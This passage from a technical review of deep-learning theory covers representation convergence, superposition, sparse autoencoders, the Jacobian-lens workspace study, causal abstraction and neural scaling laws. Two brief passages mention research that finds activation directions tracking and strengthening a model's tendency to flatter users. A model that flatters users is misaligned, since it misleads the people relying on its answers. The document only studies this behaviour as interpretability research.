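Models with the same data, architecture and objective agree at much finer scales, but the other pairs differ in several of these at once. A cleaner test would train the same architecture on different data. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi came close to this. Lenc and Vedaldi used a small trained layer to connect part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places, a collection of scenes. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. So networks don't need the same photographs to learn compatible features. But the connecting layer can stretch or mix directions, so the result doesn't show that distances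 between images were the same in both networks.

Statistics that many datasets share offer one explanation. Language models often arrange the months in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to a symmetry in text: how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. Each row of the table of associations is then the previous row shifted by one month. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the calendar, and the slowest pair gives month $m$ the coordinates

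$$\big(\cos(2\pi m/12),\ \sin(2\pi m/12)\big),$$

which lie on a circle. Any learner whose leading directions follow these waves will find the circle, whatever its architecture. It even survived in moderately sized embeddings when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls the statistics. For months, the time of year could play this role, because it also affects how often each month appears near a word like "snow".

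Different datasets could resemble each other because they record the same world or because people's habits shaped them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models. All the maps roughly matched the way people perceive colours to be arranged. Since the photographs and the text are separate datasets, this is some of the better evidence that a common source can produce common structure. However, it covers only colour, and people chose what to photograph and write about, so human habits could still explain some of the resemblance.

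Training can also decide whether two networks agree. Consider a linear autoencoder with a single number $e$ as the encoder and $w$ as the decoder. Perfect reconstruction requires only $ew=1$. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $C=e^2-w^2$ at its initial value, so training ends with

$$e^2=\frac{C+\sqrt{C^2+4}}{2}.$$

If $C$ is 1.5 in one run and −1.5 in another, $e^2$ ends at 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so squared distances differ by a factor of four however much data the runs see. With several directions, each can be stretched by a different amount, which changes the shape of the representation. A small penalty on large weights removes the difference by favouring $e=w=1$ in both runs. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with larger linear autoencoders, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for CKA or neighbours at any finite sample size without such a penalty, but agreement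 was reliable from 4,096 examples when the penalty was added.

Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) covers deep linear networks. The proof may not extend to other training rules, because the autoencoder example shows that the same architecture and data can produce agreement or disagreement. Nonlinear networks may also agree under a wider range of conditions. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the weight penalty, contrary to the team's prediction.

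The training objective also affects the distances a network learns. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, two contrastive objectives learn the same ordering of distances but different values. If one learner gives a squared distance $D$, the other gives $2(1-e^{-D/(2t)})$, where $t$ is a setting of the first objective. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. This would explain why networks agree on neighbours but not on distances. However, real vision and language models differ mainly in how they order the distances. After Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, allowing any increasing curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

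### Translation without paired examples

If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to match them without knowing which points correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025) translate between models' embeddings, the vectors that represent their inputs, without any paired examples. Their method relies on cycle consistency, which means that translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original. The translated vectors also have to fit the arrangement of the other model's vectors, because a translator could otherwise swap "cat" and "dog" in one direction, swap them back in the other, and still meet the first condition.

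Successful translation would show more than shared neighbours. In the five-point example, we can distinguish a from b by their distances to the other points, but not by nearest neighbours alone, because swapping them leaves every neighbour relation unchanged. But a flexible translator can correct for differences in shape, so translation could succeed even if the original distances differed.

Koepke and colleagues object that work on matching without pairs has used restricted settings and doesn't scale to real data that mix images and text. One study of matching between vision and language, for example, used CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The differences in neighbour overlap suggest that translating between two models of the same kind is easier.

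### Agreement, dimension and meaning

Convergence doesn't show that a representation is low-dimensional. Two networks that copy a thousand independent inputs unchanged have a CKA of 1, but their representations have a thousand dimensions. Low dimension doesn't imply convergence either, since two networks could each keep a different three directions. CKA can be high even when representations match in only a few directions, because it gives most weight to the largest eigenvalues. In the ImageNet comparison, three eigenmodes carried 80% of the weight, so what vision and language models share may be much simpler than what either represents.

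Agreement between networks doesn't show that they share human concepts. If every photograph of a cow in the training data includes grass, two networks may both group cows by the grass and agree perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs both for horses and for cows seen in the dark, it could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Measures based on how representations vary together can't distinguish these two interpretations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the inference that they converge on a shared underlying reality, partly because an event in the world isn't a representation that networks could converge on.

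Comparing networks with people, as in the colour experiment, is more direct, but researchers often design and select models to behave like humans. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this preference could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

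## Does interpretability find few features or many?

Two networks can agree on which inputs are similar even if nobody knows which features either one uses. Interpretability researchers try to identify the features inside a single network, and some of their results about its representations seem to conflict. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with up to 34 million features. Other experiments suggest that a single direction in a model's activations can track or shift a broad behaviour, such as flattering the user.

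### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example has three features in a plane. Their unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ point 120 degrees apart, so the overlap of any two is $\cos 120^\circ=-\tfrac12$. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activation is $x=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$, and its dot product with $v_1$ is

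$$v_1\cdot x=a_1-\tfrac12(a_2+a_3).$$

When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU neuron turns the negative readings into zeros, so the later layers recover all three strengths exactly. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads as $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel and the information is lost.

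The scheme therefore works if features are rarely active together. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

Wide layers have far more room for features. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, and the interference from $k$ active features adds up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, a typical inactive feature gets a false reading of about 0.16. This typical value hardly depends on how many features the layer stores, but the largest false reading grows with that number. Among 34 million random directions, the largest would be about 0.85, nearly as strong as the reading from an active feature. With 25 active features, it would be about 0.4.

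### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers don't know the feature directions in advance, so they use a sparse autoencoder to learn candidates from a large sample of activations. An encoder turns each activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d.$$

The columns of $W_d$, called the dictionary, are the candidate directions, and $z$ gives their strengths. Training minimises

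$$|x-\hat x|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the first term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the activation. The second term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Without it, such a wide network could copy its input.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. For one feature of strength $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates the strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes several newer designs, including TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Researchers using TopK set the number of active features per token themselves, so that number doesn't measure how many the model uses.

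Even very large dictionaries leave errors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and fits the normalised squared error, roughly the share of variance left unexplained, with

$$L=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. Raising $C$ from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduces the error from 31% to 24%. The error given by the formula never falls below 9%. This remaining error could be noise or structure that doesn't consist of sparse directions, and we can't tell which from the fit.

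### Why the count depends on the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has by setting its number of columns. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do* (2026) uses dictionaries of 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B, but this doesn't mean that the Llama model has twice as many features as the Gemma model.

Larger dictionaries tend to split features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and compares dictionary size to a limit on resolution. Splitting eventually stops being useful. In a model for medical images, *Med-SegLens* (2026) found that larger dictionaries fragmented features but also contained many more dead features, which are hardly ever active.

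The autoencoder's sparsity penalty itself favors merging and splitting features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog activates both. Using both directions incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single unit direction halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by learning a "dog" direction that includes "animal", and its "animal" feature then does not activate on dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal dictionary must satisfy, so better training alone won't necessarily remove them.

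Some features don't fit along one direction. As the previous section described, the months of the year can lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions. An autoencoder that may use only one direction at a time has to approximate the circle with several directions. Four directions evenly spaced around the circle leave 18% of the variance unexplained, twelve leave 2.3% and forty leave 0.2%. A larger dictionary will therefore split the same circle into more "features". Anthropic researchers reported a similar case in 2025. A language model tracked the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and a family of sparse features divided the curve into overlapping stretches. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes grouping the dictionary's columns so that a whole subspace can count as one feature.

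Tests on data whose true features are known give further reason for caution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with 256 true features, and none of its 200 runs recovered them all. Increasing the dictionary from 256 to 512 columns raised the average number of close matches from about 0.3 to 9. These results come from one kind of artificial data, but they show that a dictionary can have enough columns for every feature and still miss most of them.

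In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify another source of error. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along its first principal component. Such a layer has barely more than one dimension by participation ratio. An autoencoder can explain 99.96% of the layer's variance while missing 33% of what lies outside that component. Different runs also rebuild the component from different features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Much of this disagreement came from the method. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features common to two runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

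### One direction for a behaviour

Researchers can also start with a behaviour and look for a direction associated with it. In the 2025 work on persona vectors, a model answered questions under instructions that encouraged a trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, and under instructions that discouraged it. Subtracting the average activation under the discouraging instructions from the average under the encouraging ones gives a vector. The projection of new activations onto this vector tracks the trait, and adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait.

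Almost any two sets of activations have different averages, so the vector between those averages is not in itself evidence that it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by changing the activations along the vector and comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in another direction. Even a successful test doesn't show that the trait is a single feature. If a trait raises 50 perpendicular features by 0.1 each, the averages differ by one vector of length 0.71. One number, the amount of that vector added, can then control behaviour that depends on 50 features.

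### Belief states

Some low-dimensional structure follows from the prediction task. Suppose a hidden process has three states and produces one token at each step. The best possible predictor doesn't need the whole history of tokens, only its current belief $b$, the probability of each state. After seeing token $y$, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\sum_s b(s)\,P(s',y\mid s).$$

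Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, so two numbers contain all the information that past tokens provide about future ones. Histories that lead to the same belief belong to the same group under Shalizi and Moore's criterion. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens from small processes of this kind and found that a linear map could recover the geometry of the beliefs from the models' activations.

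The number of dimensions can still grow quickly. Three hidden variables with eight states each have 512 joint states, and a belief over them takes 511 numbers. If the variables are independent given the tokens, three separate beliefs contain the same information in 21 numbers. Later work on factored representations reports that transformers tend to learn the smaller representation. These experiments use artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers know. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so it is harder to say which beliefs a language model should represent.

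### A small workspace in a large model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

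$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space contains the activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, with positive weights.

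In the middle layers, the J-space's directions span most of the available dimensions, so it isn't a low-dimensional subspace. But typically only about 25 of the directions are active at once, and adding another improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together, the active directions account for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether this small part controls behaviour. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swapped the model's "spider" and "ant" coordinates and left the rest of the activation unchanged, it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked earlier in the network than swaps of the answers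 themselves, which suggests that the "spider" coordinate didn't just encode the answer "8".

To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the researchers built a vector for each concept by subtracting one average activation from another, much as in the work on persona vectors. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately while the model either reported an item it had chosen, such as a sport, or answered two-step questions.

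| Part swapped | Swaps that changed the report | Swaps that changed the two-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A report counted as changed if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and an answer counted as changed if the new answer was the most likely output. The J-space part accounted for about 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, so most of the variance had little effect on these behaviours.

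The same information can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in a model's internal coordinates while it read a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language outside the swapped coordinates. Similarly, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers reduced two-step reasoning to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

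When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present across the middle layers at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer, so the figure of 25 doesn't mean 25 separate ideas. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that several tokens often describe one object or scene.

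The J-lens also favours certain directions by construction. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which it picks out a unit direction $v$ is

$$|J_\ell v|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the response is across token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a change raises an output by 10 in half of contexts and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens doesn't detect the effect. Variance doesn't appear in the formula, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a selected direction can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of it. The J-space's small share of variance therefore isn't evidence of a special role, and the swaps are much better evidence.

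Independent support is mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the external commentary that his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are already closely related in the model. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, but treats the J-lens as a rough approximation to it.

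### Does the network follow the algorithm?

The spider experiment tests an algorithm that finds the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. Causal abstraction makes such tests systematic. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and run the network on two inputs. They then copy one part's activation from the second run into the first and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

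*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first computes $S=x+y$ and then adds $z$. On the input $(1,2,3)$ it gives 6. If $S$ comes from the input $(4,5,6)$ instead, the result should be $4+5+3=12$. If swapping the corresponding activations in the network gives the predicted answer for every such pair of inputs, and the network passes the same test for $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is stricter than training a classifier to read $x+y$ from the activations, because a classifier can find information that the network never uses.

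They applied the method to sentence pairs with several quantifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves these problems by comparing matching phrases and combining the results up a tree. A classifier based on BERT reached 88% accuracy on new examples, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree. A simpler recurrent network showed no such structure, but it reached only 46% on new examples despite nearly perfect accuracy in training. The comparison is therefore mostly between a network that learned the task and one that didn't.

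More than one algorithm can pass the test on the same network. Suppose a layer copies $x$, $y$ and $z$ into three neurons, and the output neuron adds all three at once. If $x=1$ and $z=3$, replacing the first two neurons' values with 4 and 5 gives 12, as $(x+y)+z$ predicts. Replacing the last two with 5 and 6 also gives 12, as $x+(y+z)$ predicts. Both algorithms pass, although the network computes neither $x+y$ nor $y+z$.

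In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem becomes much worse if researchers may use any map, however complicated, between the algorithm's variables and the activations. For each prediction, such a map can supply an activation that makes the later layers produce the right output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, and under mild assumptions almost any algorithm fits almost any network. In their experiments, flexible maps matched an algorithm even to language models with random weights.

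One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This helps, but it assumes that networks store their variables in a simple way, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Testing on new inputs exposes a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to run the algorithm itself. Untrained networks are a useful control, because a map that fits them equally well isn't evidence of what training did. The J-lens swaps mostly avoid the problem, since Gurnee and colleagues computed the directions from general text and didn't adjust them to make each swap succeed.

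### Stored, active and in control

Findings of "few" and "many" features mostly don't conflict, because they count different things. A model may *store* millions of features, while only a small fraction are *active* on a given token and one variable *controls* a particular behaviour. None of these counts tightly limits the others. For example, there are more than $2^{330}$ ways to choose 25 active directions from a stored set of 100,000, so a few active features can still represent a wide variety of content.

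The number of stored features is the least certain of the three, because feature splitting and curved features leave no agreed unit for counting. The number of active features depends on the size of the dictionary and on how strongly the method favours sparsity. The number of variables that control a behaviour is the easiest to test, but the result applies only to the behaviour tested, as the Spanish passage shows.

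Sparse activity might also explain how a layer with millions of features can have an intrinsic dimension of only about 20. If $k$ features are active and their strengths vary freely, the activation lies on a $k$-dimensional piece of the space. Other inputs activate other features, so their activations lie on other pieces, and together the pieces can span the whole layer. But the estimators measure distances between neighbouring points rather than counting active features, so the similarity between 20 dimensions and 25 active J-lens directions may be a coincidence.

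## Why do a few numbers predict performance at scale?

You can predict roughly how well a larger version of a language model will perform without knowing which features the model uses. Among models that share a design, the average loss on new text falls smoothly as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation grow. Each relation is close to a power law, so multiplying one of these quantities by ten always removes about the same fraction of the part of the loss that depends on it. Researchers call these relations neural scaling laws, and companies use them to plan large training runs from small ones. The laws describe only performance, not weights, representations or individual predictions.

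### Fitting the loss

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and a finite dataset. $A$ and $B$ set the sizes of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

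*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refits Hoffmann and colleagues' data and obtains $E=1.82$, $A=478$, $B=2{,}144$, $a=0.347$ and $b=0.367$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of $1.82+0.08+0.07=1.97$. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the 0.08 to 0.04 and leave the other two terms unchanged.

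Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended using most of any extra computation to increase model size. With ten times the computation, its fit implies a model 5.4 times larger and a dataset 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times larger.

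Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with two-layer transformers. The best model size and dataset size grew with computation at nearly the same rate when they counted the embeddings. Without the embeddings, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the exponent for data was 0.39 rather than Kaplan's 0.27. In earlier studies, researchers also blamed the learning-rate schedule, which may matter more in deeper models.

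Leaving out the irreducible loss $E$ also makes the fitted exponent far too small. If the reducible part of the loss halves from 0.2 to 0.1 while $E$ stays at 1.8, the total falls by only 5%. For six Pythia models, omitting $E$ nearly halved the exponent. Estimates of the data exponent also differ. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, while a later replication using the same data found 0.37.

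The sum itself is only an approximation, because it assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. They added one exponent, $k$, to allow for this:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k$$

This typically reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For three runs with more parameters and more data than any in the fit, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. For seven such runs on another dataset, it hardly changed (2.5% to 2.3%). These errors look small because they are percentages of the total loss. In the 70-billion-parameter example, only 8% of the total loss is reducible.

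Other teams have fitted more flexible functions. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lets several inputs vary at once and reports considerably better extrapolation. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the simple formula for $L(N,D)$ with a small neural network fitted to the data, which nearly halved the error on held-out runs. They also found that the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes, and that the fits depended on which runs they included. A theory that claims to explain an exponent therefore has no single measured value to match.

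### Smaller regions, weaker patterns and rarer skills

The oldest of these explanations is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network maps its data onto a surface of intrinsic dimension $d$ and uses its parameters to divide this surface into regions. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, so the width shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. If the network approximates the target by a straight line or plane in each region, its error grows as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power. That gives the prediction that *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) quotes:

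$$a \approx \frac{4}{d}$$

For $d=20$ the exponent is 0.2, so ten times as many parameters leave 63% of the reducible loss.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks that learned from teacher networks, where they could vary $d$ widely, and on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. They measured $d$ from the final layer's activations, so the test requires a trained network.

For language, the result of the test depends heavily on how the exponent is fitted. An early exponent of 0.07, fitted without $E$, implies a dimension of 57, while the refitted 0.347 implies about 12. Mabrok's final-layer estimates for six language models ranged from 11 to 17. Their agreement with the second figure is weak evidence, because such estimates depend on the method used and these were made on different models from those used in the fits.

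In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues found more indirect evidence that the geometry of the inputs matters. When they merged the classes of an image dataset into broader ones, the exponent for data stayed the same, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the details of the labels. They also relate the dimension $d$ to how quickly a kernel's eigenvalues fall, at least in linear models.

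This leads to an explanation based on spectra. The section on renormalisation derived a learning curve from a kernel whose eigenvalues follow a power law, and a similar argument works for model size. Suppose the pattern ranked $k$ contributes $k^{-1-s}$ to the loss until the model learns it, and a model with $N$ parameters learns the top $N$ patterns. Adding up the rest gives

$$\sum_{k>N} k^{-1-s} \approx \frac{N^{-s}}{s},$$

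so the exponent is $s$. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked this out for a model with random, fixed features. They showed that the features extend the power law in the data's spectrum and turn it into a power law in the loss. Their model also makes a prediction that a straight-line fit can't: performance should level off where the power law in the spectrum ends. The difficulty in applying this to a language model is deciding which spectrum to measure, since rich training changes the kernel.

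Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the patterns with discrete skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If skill $k$ is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-1-s}$, and larger models learn more skills in order of frequency, the sum above applies again and $a=s$. Data limit learning in a different way, because a model has to see a skill a certain number of times to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn therefore has a frequency proportional to $1/D$, so the number of skills grows as $D^{1/(1+s)}$ and the exponent for data is

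$$b = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

This relation is easier to test than either exponent alone, because it doesn't require a list of skills. With $a=0.35$, the simplest version of the theory predicts $b=0.26$, which is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues first reported but well below the corrected 0.37.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for skills directly, by grouping tokens whose errors would push a language model's weights in similar directions. Some groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a numbered list. But the group sizes depend on the clustering method, so they are only a rough check on the assumed frequencies.

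### Interference between features

All three explanations so far need some regularity in the data to set the exponent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes one that mostly doesn't. Its toy model compresses up to 10,240 features, which appear with different frequencies, into a vector of width $m$ and is trained to recover them. The researchers controlled how many features shared the space by changing the weight decay.

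When the network stored only the most frequent features, the loss came from the features it left out. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature was proportional to $i^{-q}$, with $q>1$, the loss fell approximately as $m^{-(q-1)}$, where $m$ is the network's width, as in the skills explanation. When the network stored every feature in superposition, the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between random directions is $1/m$, so the squared error is also proportional to $1/m$. This scaling held for several quite different frequency distributions, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

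Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between token vectors in the final matrix, which converts activations into token scores. The squared overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

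The match is encouraging, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that measurements of the final matrix don't show what limits the loss in the rest of the network. Width also isn't the same as parameter count. In Hoffmann and colleagues' models, $N$ grows as about $m^{2.5}$, so a loss proportional to $1/m$ would give $a=0.4$, fairly close to the fitted 0.35. But this conversion depends on how the designers increased depth with width. Liu and colleagues say they can't predict $a$ because they don't know how the loss depends on depth. A more direct test would change the overlaps at fixed width and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

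### Statistics of language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) consider only the exponent for data. They argue that with more data, a model can use words further back in the text. This extends the idea behind the random hierarchy model, where a network can learn a correlation only when there is enough data to distinguish it from sampling noise.

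Their calculation needs two statistics. The strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. In a dataset of $D$ tokens, sampling noise in the correlations is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The furthest usable distance $n^*$ is where signal and noise are equal:

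$$(n^*)^{-\beta}\propto D^{-1/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its remaining loss comes from the text it can't yet use, and

$$L-E\;\propto\;(n^*)^{-\gamma}\;\propto\;D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

| Dataset | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

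For TinyStories, the theory predicts that ten times as much data should multiply the usable distance by 3.7 and reduce the reducible loss to 65% of its previous value. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on datasets of many sizes, and the theory's predictions matched the measured learning curves within their uncertainties over most of the range. They also plotted separate learning curves for token predictions based on different numbers of previous tokens. These curves nearly coincided after the researchers rescaled them by powers of $n$ that the theory fixes in advance. This is a harder test than matching one slope because it involves many curves.

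The theory doesn't need a made-up model of language, and it has no parameters to adjust to the learning curves. But most long contexts occur only once, so counting can't give a reliable value for $\gamma$. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the best models they had trained. Several kinds of model, including some that aren't transformers, gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is mostly a property of the text. They also rescaled the total loss without subtracting $E$, which treats the irreducible loss as negligible over the range they tested. This is one reason not to compare their exponents directly with the 0.37 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models.

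Another limitation is that the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas large models handle more than 100,000. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured how much open language models gain each time the available context doubles. In long documents, the gain shrank as a power of the context length at every scale they measured. This makes it more plausible that the power law for uncertainty continues, but doesn't show that more training data would keep extending the usable context in the same way.

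### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore go further than the superposition paper and argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures. They expect the loss to fall as $1/m$ with the width $m$ because of interference, and as $1/\ell$ with the number of layers $\ell$ because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. The number of parameters $N$ is about $12m^2\ell$. In the best design, width and depth grow together, so $N$ grows as $m^3$ and the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. They also use softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities, to derive an exponent of $1/3$ for data. When the correct probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the gradients shrink and slow learning to this rate. Together, the two exponents of $1/3$ give an exponent of $1/6$ for computation.

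These values are close to the refitted 0.347 and 0.367, and the $1/6$ is close to the 0.18 that the refit implies for computation. On this view, the data mainly affect the constants $A$ and $B$, which determine how best to divide a budget. However, Liu and Gore proposed the values after the main fits were known, and in their position paper they call for more work to verify the hypothesis.

Other evidence suggests that the exponents do depend on the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the exponents can also change with data preprocessing and with whether the network learns features.

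In the clearest experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sets of sequences, each closer to real language than the last. The simplest set came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. The next set came from small transformers trained on text.

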